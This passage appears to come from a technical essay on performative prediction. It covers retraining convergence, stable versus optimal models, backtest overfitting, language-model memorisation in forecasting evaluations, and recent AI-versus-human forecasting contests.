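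The service could solve the problem by moving its forecast only halfway towards the latest average. The forecast would go from 5 to 4.5 and then 4.55. Pooling the data from the last two rounds also works in this example. Khorsandi and colleagues studied this kind of pooling in a version of the theory that measures how people respond to changes in the model's predictions, not its parameters. With pooling, they could guarantee convergence for responses up to about 15% stronger than without it. Neither remedy helps in a simple case where raising the forecast raises the outcome by even more, because every correction then goes in the same direction.

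Retraining can also fail to converge when people barely respond, if the loss is not strongly convex. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the loss is yθ, θ must lie between −1 and 1, and deploying θ makes y equal to εθ. If ε is 0.01 and θ starts at 0.5, y becomes 0.005, so the best model on the new data is θ = −1. That makes y equal to −0.01, so the best model is now θ = 1, and retraining keeps switching between the two extremes. Adding a penalty of 0.05θ² prevents this, because each round of retraining then multiplies θ by −0.1 and θ quickly approaches zero, though the penalised model may fit the data less well.

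### A simulated lender

Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender to see how retraining behaves on more realistic data. They used 18,357 credit records, about 45% of them from people who had defaulted. Applicants could alter three of the ten features: how much of their credit they used, and how many open credit lines and property loans they had. Each of these moved by ε times the weight the model gave it, in the direction that lowered the predicted risk. The changes did not affect whether anyone defaulted. The lender fitted a logistic regression, with a penalty for large weights, and retrained it on the altered records.

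When ε was small, retraining converged within a few rounds. When ε was large, it did not converge.

The theorem guaranteed convergence only for the runs with ε = 0.01. The penalty set γ at about 0.054, and β was at least 2, so ε had to be below about 0.027. At ε = 0.01, a weight of 1 on a feature leads applicants to shift it by a hundredth of its standard deviation, which is hardly gaming at all. The researchers also tried repeated gradient descent, in which the lender adjusts the model by one small step each round instead of fully retraining it. This converged for small ε, even though none of the runs met the condition that the paper had proved sufficient for it. The conditions are designed for the worst case, so failing to meet them is weak evidence that retraining will not converge.

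The simulated gaming was also unusually easy to handle. Every applicant shifted their features by the same amount, so no one gained an advantage over anyone else. A lender that knew the shift could have cancelled it by adjusting the model's constant term. In the Nairobi experiment, by contrast, people differed in how easily they could change their behaviour.

### A stable model that causes defaults

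Perdomo and colleagues also showed that stable and optimal models lie close together when the response is weak. The distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is an upper bound on how fast the loss changes with the data. With a stronger response, a stable model can be much worse than the best one.

Suppose a lender predicts a default probability p for a group of borrowers and charges them more when p is higher. The share who default is 0.05 + 0.8p. If the lender starts by predicting no defaults, 5% of the borrowers default. It retrains, predicts 5% and raises the interest rate, and then 9% default. The next round gives 12.2%, and both the prediction and the default rate converge to 25%. In each round before that, more borrowers default than the lender predicted, so raising the prediction looks like a correction.

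At 25% the predictions match the defaults exactly, and the expected squared error is 0.1875. Predicting 0% would have led to an error of only 0.05 and a fifth as many defaults. The lender's current data never contradict the stable model, because they include no loans at the lower rate. Its old records show fewer defaults, but it could easily attribute that to a better economy.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers for this reason. A lender can check whether its model is stable by retraining it on current data and seeing whether it changes. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that no comparable check exists for an optimal model, because the lender would have to know how every other model would perform once deployed. As with the calibrated but useless forecasts described earlier, a match between predictions and outcomes is weak evidence that no better model exists.

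### Learning and steering

As with the cookery videos, a new model can lower its performative risk by learning (fitting current behaviour better) or by steering (changing the behaviour). If the model in use is stable, no other model has a lower loss on the current data, so any improvement must come from steering. In the loan example, predicting 0% instead of 25% would raise the error on the current data from 0.1875 to 0.25, but the change in borrowers' behaviour would then lower the error by 0.20.

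This steering helps the borrowers, but the lender could also beat the stable model by predicting that everybody will default. It would then charge so much that 85% of them defaulted, for an error of 0.15. Performative risk measures only how well the predictions match the outcomes, so both changes count as improvements.

Sometimes an institution predicts an outcome in order to change it. Kehrenberg and colleagues use the example of American school districts that predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate and give them extra help. The schools want their warnings to be self-negating, so accuracy is a poor goal for the system. Suppose a school tutors pupils whose predicted dropout risk is above 80%, and tutoring lowers one pupil's risk from 90% to 50%. If the model predicts 90%, the pupil gets a tutor and the expected squared error is 0.41. If it predicts exactly 80%, the pupil gets no help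 and the error is 0.10. The performatively optimal model therefore leaves the pupil without a tutor. A school that wants more pupils to graduate should choose its model by the graduation rate that results from using it.

Steering is easier to call an abuse when a firm makes people worse off, or overrides what they want, to make them more predictable or profitable. The lender that predicts universal default does this, and so might a video platform that fills the page with whatever its model predicts. A platform whose users come to like what it shows them is harder to judge. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* leaves the choice of goals to the "stakeholders" rather than the engineers. This is sensible but incomplete, because a lender and its borrowers are both stakeholders and may want different things.

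Firms also differ in how much they can steer people. Moritz Hardt and colleagues define a firm's performative power as the largest average change in people's data that it could cause by changing its algorithm. Under some technical conditions, a firm can gain only a little from steering if it has little performative power. A firm with none has to take people's behaviour as given, as a small farmer has to accept the market price of wheat. In a simple model of competition, a monopolist has the most power, while two firms offering identical services have none. Real platforms are rarely identical, and users may find it hard to switch.

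### Ways to look for the optimum

Retraining does not in general lead to the optimum, so a firm that wants the optimum has to find out how people would respond to models it has not yet deployed. There are three main ways to do this.

The firm can try slightly different versions of its model, see which has the lowest performative risk and move in that direction. In the loan example, a lender predicting 25% that tried 20% would see its error fall from 0.1875 to 0.166, and further steps would take it to 0%. But a lender that started above about 58% would reduce its error by raising its predictions, and would end up predicting that everybody will default. The method is only reliable if the performative risk has only one local minimum. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a condition for this, due to John Miller and colleagues, which requires ε to be below γ/(2β), half the limit for retraining, along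 with a further assumption about the data. In the loan example ε is 0.8 and γ/β is 1, so retraining converges, but small trial changes may lead to the wrong extreme.

Trial changes need a lot of data when the response is weak. In the biased-coin example, the stable and optimal models differ in risk by only 0.0006. A firm comparing their average losses would need more than 900,000 cases under each model for the difference to be twice its standard error. In the loan example, about 900 loans at each rate would be enough to tell 25% from 20%.

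Bandit methods, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machines a gambler chooses between, explore more widely. Meena Jagadeesan and colleagues adapted them to performative prediction in 2022. After deploying a model, a firm can calculate how any other model would have scored on the same data. If it also knows a limit on how strongly people respond, it can rule out some models without trying them. Suppose the lender at 25% has plenty of data and knows that defaults change by at most 0.8 points for each point in the prediction. It can then rule out every prediction between about 41% and 91%, because no response within that limit would let them beat its current score of 0.1875. It still has to try some of the remaining predictions, which means charging real borrowers rates that may harm them.

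The third approach is to fit a model of the response. The lender could charge two interest rates, draw a straight line through the default rates and calculate the best prediction from the line. This needs far less experimentation, but the line may be wrong. Suppose the lender tries predictions of 25% and 35% and sees 25% and 33% of borrowers default. According to the line, a prediction of 0% would lead to 5% defaults. If 20% of the borrowers would default however low the interest rate, the true error at 0% would be 0.20, slightly worse than the stable model's. The lender would not discover the mistake by making more loans at the same two rates.

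The table compares what each method requires. The bandit figures come from a worst-case guarantee. The value of d is at most the number of parameters in the model.

| Method | Deployments | Data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Few if the response is weak | Depends on how often the firm deploys | May settle on a poor stable model |
| Small trial changes | At least one per parameter for each step, if tested one at a time | Very large if the response is weak | May end in the wrong valley |
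| Bandit exploration | 2^(d+2) times as many to halve the average excess loss: 8 times for d = 1, 4,096 times for d = 10 | A fresh sample after each deployment | Impractical with many parameters |
| Fitted response | A few, different enough to show the response | Four times as much to halve the sampling error | More data cannot correct the wrong kind of curve |

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compared two retraining schedules. A firm can deploy an updated model after every new case, or collect many cases between deployments. With the first schedule, reducing the squared distance from the stable model to a tenth of its value takes about ten times as many deployments and ten times as much data. With one version of the second, it takes only about three times as many deployments but 40 times as much data. In their simulations, frequent deployment generally worked better when people responded weakly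 to the model, and rare deployment when they responded strongly.

For most firms, fitting a curve to people's responses is probably the only practical way to look for an optimum, because bandit methods are nowhere near able to handle a model with hundreds of parameters. The firm should try the recommended model on a small group first, because the fitted curve is least reliable for models unlike those already tried.

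### Outside changes and unrepresentative samples

The original theorem assumes that the data change only because the model changes. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, let a share α of the data come from a source that the model does not affect but that may drift for other reasons. The stable model then changes over time, and retraining has to track it.

They found that data from people who do not respond can make retraining easier by raising the limit on ε from γ/β to γ/((1 − α)β). In the bypass example, suppose drivers never see the forecast on half of all days, and the delay on those days averages 4 minutes. The overall average becomes 7 − 0.6θ, and the forecasts settle at about 4.4 minutes instead of swinging ever more widely. If roadworks add another minute to the delay on those days each round, the stable forecast rises by about 0.3 minutes a round, and the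 retrained forecast stays roughly 0.2 minutes below it. Lee and Zrnic prove that the total extra loss from this lag grows at most in proportion to how far the stable model moves, so retraining copes well with slow drift but badly with sudden changes.

A firm may also test a model on a small group before releasing it to everyone, and the two groups may respond differently. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies how wrong the test can be. In the worst case, the people in the sample fulfil the predictions and everybody else negates them. For example, a firm might test a new routing app on drivers in San Francisco, who trust it and behave as it predicts, while drivers in the rest of the Bay Area would do the opposite. The firm would see excellent results in the test and discover the errors only after the release.

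Rodemann and colleagues prove limits on the resulting error, which grow with the share of the sample that changes in response to the predictions. They illustrate one limit with records of 60,147 people in Germany who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, at least one recorded feature had changed for 1,816 of them, or 3%. If these changes were responses to a model that assigned people to job training, the model's average loss on the whole population could exceed its loss on the sample by up to 0.3, with 95% confidence. Ordinary sampling error accounted for only 0.01 of this. The loss is logarithmic, and predicting 50% for everyone would score 0.69, so a gap of 0.3 would be large. But 0.3 is a worst-case limit, and the real gap may be much smaller.

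The result means that the more of its clients an employment agency helps, the less it learns from them about everyone else. Rodemann and colleagues advise using the model trained before anyone responded, and estimating from the later data how many people will respond. This gives the tightest guarantee, but it is not always the best choice, since retraining lowered the performative risk from 0.2020 to 0.2006 in the biased-coin example.

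### Field evidence

Researchers have tested very little of this theory on real people. Perdomo and colleagues used real borrowers' credit records but simulated how the borrowers responded. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues used synthetic data and a similar simulator. Rodemann and colleagues call their German example a "mere illustration", because agencies rarely keep the records of past predictions that a proper application would need. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mention a study of a dropout warning system in Wisconsin, but it tested whether predictions affected pupils' outcomes, not whether retraining converges.

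The Nairobi experiment probably comes closest to a field test of a fitted response. But the researchers did not repeatedly retrain a rule on the participants' responses, so the experiment provides no evidence about convergence.

A bank would also struggle to check whether the convergence theorem applies to it. It can calculate γ and β from its loss function and data, but ε is a limit that must hold for every pair of models it might deploy, and it has seen data from only a few of them. It can more easily track whether successive versions of its model are getting closer together, though changes unrelated to the model could keep them apart even if people respond only weakly to it.

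### Whether equilibrium is the right goal

*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* objects to searching for an equilibrium at all. Institutions, staff and the public keep changing along with the model, so the best model today may not be the best next year. The paper recommends overseeing the model continuously and requiring only that it do better than whatever the organisation does now. It cites a project to reduce pretrial detention in which researchers compared their model with the rule court services already used to set priorities, rather than with a theoretical optimum.

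The objection is strongest where people learn, as when drivers stop trusting a forecast. Researchers have extended the convergence results to populations with some memory, but only by assuming further limits on how strongly people respond. A stable model may also no longer exist when the assumptions about behaviour change slightly. Jagadeesan and colleagues showed in 2021 that this can happen in a standard model of strategic applicants when some applicants don't behave strategically.

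Even a moving equilibrium can be a useful guide, as Lee and Zrnic's results on slow drift suggest. The paper itself returns to stability when discussing how to evaluate a model that changes its own data. Its answer is to combine the search for stable models with constant monitoring and institutions that can revise the goals.

Comparing a model with current practice would catch some failures that a test for stability misses. The lender whose model settled at 25% would pass the stability test, but if it had kept some randomly chosen borrowers on the original interest rate, it would have seen 5% of them default.

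## Testing a model before it is deployed

To check a new model before using it, a bank usually runs a backtest. It applies the model to old applications and compares the predictions with what the borrowers later did. Traders test their rules on old prices in the same way. A backtest takes few resources, and a model that does badly in one is rarely worth deploying. A good result is harder to interpret, because the people in the old data were not responding to the new model.

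### What old data leave out

Suppose the bank collected its records while using a model with parameters φ, so the records come from D(φ). A backtest of a new model θ estimates its average loss on D(φ), but the bank wants to know the model's performative risk, which is its average loss on D(θ). More records from the same period would make the estimate more precise but would not correct for the difference between D(φ) and D(θ).

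A backtest can make a model look either worse or better than it would be in use. It would lead the lender whose predictions had settled at 25% to reject a prediction of 0%, even though 0% would do better in use. For the nine traders who all spotted the same mispricing, it would overstate the return tenfold.

The theory of performative prediction puts a limit on this error. If moving a data point by one unit changes the loss by at most L, and the sensitivity is ε, the average loss on the old data differs from the performative risk by at most Lε|θ − φ|. A backtest is therefore most reliable for a small change to a model already in use. Analysts can also add an assumed response to the backtest. Trading firms, for example, assume that each order moves the price by a certain amount, but they can't use old prices to confirm this for orders nobody placed.

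Backtests also go wrong for reasons that have nothing to do with people's responses.

### The best of 100 worthless strategies

Traders often judge a strategy by its annual Sharpe ratio, the average yearly return divided by the volatility (the standard deviation of yearly returns). A worthless strategy has a true average return of zero. Its Sharpe ratio measured over one year is that year's return divided by the volatility, so it has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If returns are roughly normal, testing 100 independent worthless strategies on one year of data is therefore like drawing 100 numbers from a standard normal distribution.

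Let Φ(x) be the probability that one draw is below x. The expected number of draws above x is 100(1 − Φ(x)), which equals 1 at x = 2.33 and 1/e, or 0.37, at x = 2.68. In this range it shrinks roughly exponentially, like e^(−(x − 2.33)/0.35). The chance that no draw exceeds x is close to e raised to minus the expected number. This makes the largest draw follow approximately a Gumbel distribution, whose mean here is 2.33 + 0.577 × 0.35, or about 2.5. The 0.577 is Euler's constant, γ. For N strategies, the same reasoning gives

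E[best] ≈ (1 − γ)Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γΦ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne)).

A trader who sees only the winner would think it excellent, but its expected return next year is zero.

A longer test helps, because the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratio over y years is 1/√y. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) used this to calculate a minimum backtest length in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*. The best of 100 worthless strategies has an expected ratio of 1 over a 6.4-year backtest. Over five years, the best of only 45 has the same expected ratio.

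Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed a correction for strategies that have already won such a search. It first calculates S₀, the ratio that the best of N worthless strategies should reach by luck, by multiplying the formula above by the standard deviation of the ratios across all the strategies tried. It then asks how far the winner's ratio S exceeds S₀:

DSR = Φ[(S − S₀)√(T − 1) / √(1 − g₃S + ¼(g₄ − 1)S²)].

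Here T is the number of returns, and S and S₀ are ratios per period, not per year. The skewness g₃ and kurtosis g₄ adjust for lopsided returns and for extreme gains and losses, which make the estimated ratio less reliable.

Suppose the winner of 100 trials has an annual ratio of 3 over 250 trading days, with normal returns. If the trader had tested only this strategy, S₀ would be zero and the formula would give 99.8%. Allowing for the other 99 trials reduces this to 68%, well short of the usual 95% standard. The correction is somewhat severe, because it compares the winner with a single strategy whose true ratio is 2.5. The actual chance that the best of 100 independent worthless strategies would stay below 3 is 87%, which is still below 95%.

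The correction depends on an accurate count of the trials. Bailey and López de Prado note that researchers and investors tend to report only their successes. Counting is difficult even for a researcher who reports every trial, because 100 small variations on one rule amount to far fewer than 100 independent trials.

The course notes *Backtesting and Validation* also describe a test for overfitting that divides the past data into blocks. The analyst picks the best strategy on half of the blocks, checks its rank on the other half, and repeats this for every way of splitting them. If the strategies are worthless, the chosen one ranks below the median on the other blocks about 50% of the time. The notes recommend rejecting a strategy if this happens in more than 5% of the splits. A strategy that passes is probably based on a real pattern in the old prices, but the pattern may still disappear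 as traders exploit it.

### Language models that remember the outcome

Old data can also contain information that nobody had at the time. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025), the energy company Enron later drastically revised its earnings for 1998 to 2001, and many databases no longer give the original figures. A model tested on the revised figures could avoid Enron's shares by using information that investors did not have.

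With a language model, the problem can remain even if the input is clean. The training text of a model that learned from writing in 2023 probably covers what happened in 2008, so the model may be recalling 2008 rather than forecasting it. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, tested this with a version of GPT-4o whose training text ended in October 2023. They asked it for American economic figures by date, without supplying any data. Its average error for the unemployment rate was 0.03 percentage points for months between 1990 and September 2023, and 0.26 points for later months.

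Instructing GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010 did not help. When the researchers asked whether economic growth in a given quarter had exceeded 2.5%, the model was right for 97.6% of the quarters before this artificial cutoff and 98.0% of those after it. For quarters after its training text actually ended, it was right only 40% of the time. That figure is very imprecise because there were only about five such quarters, but performance also fell sharply on the monthly figures.

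Hiding names worked poorly too. The researchers removed company names, numbers, places and dates from the opening statements of calls in which executives discuss results with investors. From one of these masked statements, GPT-4o still recognised the furniture company Ethan Allen and correctly dated the call to the first quarter of 2018. It identified the company in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and in more than 85% of calls by each of seven large technology companies. These are among the most written-about companies in the world, so masking may hide small companies better. But Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that a model that can't name the company may still recognise the industry or the state of the economy.

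They also argue that no instruction can solve the problem. A correct answer could come from skill or from memory, and a wrong one could come from a model that remembers the outcome but answers as if it didn't. Without further assumptions, we can't tell these cases apart from the answers alone. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) accepts that masking and instructions fail, and tries to diagnose the bias instead of removing it.

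*Large Language Models* (2024) is more optimistic, arguing that economists can manage the leakage through their choice of model and research design. Lopez-Lira and colleagues partly agree, since they recommend models trained only on text from before a given date, or tests on events after the training text ends. But they reject a large test on old events with a few recent ones added as a check. With 20 recent events, the standard error of the success rate is about 11 percentage points, so a fall from 75% to 60% could easily be due to chance.

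Even a model's official knowledge cutoff is unreliable. When Paleka and colleagues told GPT-4o that its knowledge ended in November 2023, a month later than its developer said, it gave the date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that November. It might have guessed, since in October newspapers were already discussing a visit. A model's release date is a safer limit, as long as the developer doesn't later add news to its system prompt.

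### Questions and searches that give away the answer

A forecaster can also infer some answers from the fact that a backtest is being run. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster who knows that the test is being run in 2025 and that the answer is already settled can infer that it is "no". They found this kind of flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test and at least 10% in another.

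Tests built from news reports have a related problem, since newspapers mostly report things that happened. In one such set, even simple classifiers got more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions right by using shortcuts. The set also included many questions that nobody would have asked beforehand, such as whether a body would be found in a rubbish bin on a particular block in Detroit.

Search engines can also leak information about later events into a test. Forecasting systems usually look for news, so researchers restrict the search to pages from before the supposed forecast date. Even if these pages are old, the search engine's ranking can reflect later events. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 and got results about American politics, although the date had little political meaning until the attack on the Capitol in 2021.

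Paleka and colleagues do not claim to have shown that these leaks explain any particular system's score. Some leaks affect every system in a comparison and may not change the ranking. These leaks matter more when a company compares its system's score with the scores of people who forecast before the event.

### Too few elections

Waiting for new events avoids leakage, but the wait can be very long. In *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) calculated how many presidential elections it would take for a skilled forecaster to have a 95% chance of a better record than a pundit who tosses a coin.

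| Elections the forecaster calls correctly | Elections needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6 | 24 |
| 85% | 12 | 48 |
| 75% | 24 | 96 |
| 65% | 65 | 260 |
| 55% | 559 | 2,236 |

FiveThirtyEight had called three of the previous four elections correctly, which corresponds to the 75% row. After one election, a forecaster with that accuracy has a 37.5% chance of being ahead of the pundit and a 12.5% chance of being behind. Otherwise, they are level. Telling two good forecasters apart takes even longer. If the favourite truly has an 89% chance in every election, a forecaster who always says 89% needs 2,588 years to have a 95% chance of a better Brier score than one who always says 85%.

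State results seem to offer a way out, since each election produces about 50 of them. But if the polls are wrong in Michigan they are probably wrong in Wisconsin too. Suppose a forecaster's errors have a variance of σ² and a correlation of ρ between any two states. After T elections in N states, the variance of the forecaster's measured accuracy is

σ²(1 − ρ)/(NT) + σ²ρ/T.

Adding states to the test averages out only the variation that states don't share. With 50 states and a correlation of 0.3 between them, one election provides about as much evidence as three independent results. In a simulation that treated FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model as the truth, it took 21 elections, or 84 years, to distinguish that model from *The Economist*'s forecast using Brier scores for individual states.

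The real task is harder than these calculations suggest, because they assume that elections and forecasting skill never change. But the coin-toss comparison counts only correct calls, and predicted vote shares contain more information, though they have not settled much so far. From 2008 to 2020, forecasts based on polls missed the two-party vote share by 0.9 points on average, and forecasts based on factors such as the economy missed by 1.0. A voter also cares less about whether a 75% forecaster beats a coin than about whether 75% is roughly right, and four elections can't show that either.

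### Google Flu Trends

A model can also pass a fair test on plenty of data and then fail because the instrument that collects the data changes. Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, estimated flu levels in the United States from Google searches. Google's researchers compared about 50 million search terms with official records of doctor visits and kept 45. The estimates had a correlation of about 0.97 with the official figures on a flu season set aside for testing.

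Google Flu Trends missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and Google revised it. In early 2013 it estimated more than twice as many flu-related visits as the official count. David Lazer and colleagues reported in the journal *Science* in 2014 that its estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011.

Part of the problem was probably the search through millions of terms for ones that matched only 1,152 official data points. In a search that large, some terms will match because they rise in winter, not because they track flu. But Lazer and colleagues also blamed changes to the search engine. Google had begun to suggest related searches and to offer possible diagnoses when people typed in symptoms such as a cough. Somebody with a cold who came to Google with the same question as before could now end up making several flu searches. A test on searches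 from before the change could not have revealed this.

The searchers were responding to Google's suggestions, not to its flu estimates, so this was not quite performative prediction. But it shows that a firm can alter its own data through a product unrelated to the model. Lazer and colleagues found that projecting forward from two-week-old official figures would have been more accurate, so a simple comparison could have exposed the problem early. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

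### Forecasting events that have not happened yet

In live tests, forecasters predict events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. One of the main tests is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, its "market" questions come from forecasting sites such as Polymarket, and its "dataset" questions are generated by a program from sources such as share prices and conflict statistics. The human standard is the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people whose past forecasts have been unusually accurate.

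In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The gap between the best system, from Cassi AI, and the superforecasters had a p-value of 0.41, so a gap that large would be common between equally good forecasters. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. These often concern one-off events, where an AI system gains less from looking up large amounts of data.

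However, the superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss them in teams. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute also warns that its extrapolation becomes less reliable over time.

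Good Judgment also suspects that the AI systems copy market prices. In an earlier round, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with the prices that the test supplied. Dominus (2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by 11 August had beaten the market price after a correction for the number of tests, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. This weakens the claim that AI has learned to judge novel events, but it is not evidence that humans are better at it.

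The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a test that uses more recent human forecasts as its standard. Its professional forecasters (Pros) answer the same questions as AI programs (bots) entered by outside developers. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores of a team of the ten best bots against a team of Pros. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's score |
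|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The Pros' lead in the summer was too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935), though four of the ten Pros still scored higher than every individual bot. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI would overtake the Pros by mid-2027, a date that now looks late, if anything.

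On 5 September 2026 an AI system won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants. Other AI systems came second and fifth, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times). Before the contest ended, *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), whose writer works with one of the competing AI companies, had cautioned that such standings are "more like exhibition results" than strict comparisons.

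Contests can also reward gambling. Suppose every question depends on an election that either party is equally likely to win. An honest forecaster says 50% and gets a Brier score of 0.25. Somebody who treats one party's victory as certain is equally likely to get 0, a perfect score, or 1. That is worse on average, but if some contestants bet on each party, those who pick the winner beat the honest forecaster. Real questions are less closely linked, and nothing suggests that the AI entrants gambled. But they rely on similar language models, so their three places in the top five are weaker evidence than if they relied on different ones.

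The same caution applies to profits. Hindustan Times reports that a developer at the forecasting company Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months. If every bet had been fairly priced, the chance of this would have been at most 1 in 55,000. A million customers attempting it could produce up to 18 such winners by luck. Few customers would stake their winnings again so many times, so the result probably reflects some skill, but the number of people trying makes it less impressive.

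### Whether better AI can overcome social unpredictability

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially in teams, at forecasting events such as elections. They argued that much of the error comes from chance, which greater intelligence cannot remove. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* recounts an exchange in which Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two.

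Cowen's guess was much closer. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held up so far, though only narrowly. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* states that AI forecasters now "equal or beat" top humans, and most of the evidence supports "equal". If humans were already forecasting about as well as chance allows, AI should catch up and then stay roughly level. If AI instead came to lead the Pros by as much as the Pros led in 2025, that would count heavily against the prediction. There may never be enough results to test the prediction on elections alone, because the live tests pool election questions with questions about sport, prices and wars.

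The limit also depends on the information available to the forecaster. The uncertainty part of the Brier loss, q(1 − q), falls from 0.25 to 0.09 if early signs turn an even race into one with a 90% favourite. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead about as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. AI systems may extend this lead time further because they read so much, though they cannot read about a scandal that nobody has yet caused. Preseen's system worked through election results in Amharic for one Metaculus question and followed Vatican newsletters for another.

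These contests involve forecasts that are private in Grunberg and Modigliani's sense. When a bot gives a 30% chance that a country will restrict data centres, the government almost certainly doesn't know or care about the forecast. The contests therefore measure how well a forecaster estimates probabilities that its own forecasts don't affect. They do not test whether it can find a forecast that stays correct after publication, so a system trained to win them does not need to learn to do this.

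Toby Shevlane, a founder of the forecasting company Mantic, says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that customers use its system when making trading decisions, and that this probably has a small effect on markets. If AI systems base their probabilities partly on market prices, and traders base theirs on AI systems, the prices may come to contain less independent information than they appear to.

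Predicting how people will respond to a forecast requires a different skill from predicting an event. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier. Even a correct conditional forecast may not show what the condition causes. For example, unemployment often rises after a central bank cuts interest rates, because central banks cut rates when the economy is weak. A newspaper deciding whether to print a 40% or a 60% chance of a petrol shortage needs to know what effect printing each figure would have.

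A more capable system might learn how people respond to a forecast from psychology, history and similar past cases, so Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about chance does not rule this out. But a live contest can't check whether the system has learned it, because each weekend happens only once, with whatever forecast the newspaper printed. The contest record also becomes a poorer guide as more people follow the system's forecasts. A record built up while drivers ignored the forecasts doesn't show what happens when they all read one and drive to the petrol station.

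## Measuring how people respond after deployment

Once a hospital starts using a model, it can collect data on how staff and patients respond. If the model then becomes less accurate, there are at least three possible explanations. The patients may have changed for reasons unrelated to the model, people may be behaving differently because of it, or staff may have acted on its warnings and prevented what it predicted.

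Fybish and Susnjak illustrate all three with models that predict which patients will soon be readmitted to hospital. An ageing population changes the number of readmissions whether or not a hospital uses a model. Patients who know that high-risk people get follow-up care may exaggerate their symptoms. If the follow-up care works, fewer high-risk patients come back.

### Separating drift from response

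A group of hospitals could tell these explanations apart by combining two comparisons. In a staggered release, the hospitals start using the model in a random order. Those still waiting run it silently, so nobody acts on it. Each hospital that does use the model hides the warning for a randomly chosen holdout group of high-risk patients. Suppose 30% of the patients rated high-risk used to be readmitted, and the hospitals see these rates a year later:

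| Patients rated high-risk | Readmitted | Reason for the difference from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| All hospitals, before the release | 30% | |
| Hospitals still waiting for the model | 28% | Outside drift |
| Hospitals using the model, warning hidden | 25% | Exaggerated symptoms |
| Hospitals using the model, warning shown | 20% | Follow-up care |

When patients exaggerate, healthier people get high-risk ratings, which lowers the readmission rate among patients rated high-risk. This happens in the holdout group too, because patients don't know whose warning the computer will hide. The hospitals would have confused exaggeration with drift if they had used only a holdout group, and with the effect of follow-up care if they had used only a staggered release.

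The model now overestimates the risk of the patients it warns about by 10 points, but only 2 of those points come from outside drift. Retraining to remove the whole gap could stop useful warnings, as in the kidney failure example.

A bank that ties interest rates to predicted risk needs to know how defaults change with the size of the prediction. It could measure this by randomly raising or lowering each prediction by a few percentage points. Suppose it changes predictions of 20% to either 15% or 25%. If 22% of borrowers default in both groups, the prediction has no visible effect, and the 2-point gap from the original prediction comes from something else. If 17.5% default in the first group and 22.5% in the second, each extra point in the prediction raises the default rate by half a point.

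### How many people a trial needs

Suppose a warning system would cut a school district's dropout rate from 31% to 28%. A trial shows the warnings for 500 students and hides them for another 500. The standard error of the difference between the two rates is

√((0.31 × 0.69 + 0.28 × 0.72)/500) = 0.029,

or 2.9 points. The true effect is about one standard error, so the trial has only an 18% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

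Researchers usually aim for an 80% chance of a significant result (80% power). The true effect must then be 2.8 standard errors, which is the 1.96 needed for significance plus 0.84 so that four in five trials reach it. This requires about 3,600 students per group (2.8² × 0.4155/0.03²). Halving the effect roughly quadruples that number. A small trial that finds no significant effect is therefore weak evidence that people don't respond.

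The groups don't have to be the same size. If the district hides the warnings for only one student in ten, it needs about 20,600 students in total instead of 7,200, but only about 2,100 of them go without a warning.

### Using past predictions as data

Some firms want to estimate the response from records they already have. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) propose logging the prediction each person received and using it, alongside the person's features, as an input to a model of the outcome. The model is meant to learn M(x, ŷ), the expected outcome for a person with features x if the firm set their prediction to ŷ. A firm that knew M could enter a new model's predictions and calculate the expected outcomes before deploying it, which an ordinary backtest can't show.

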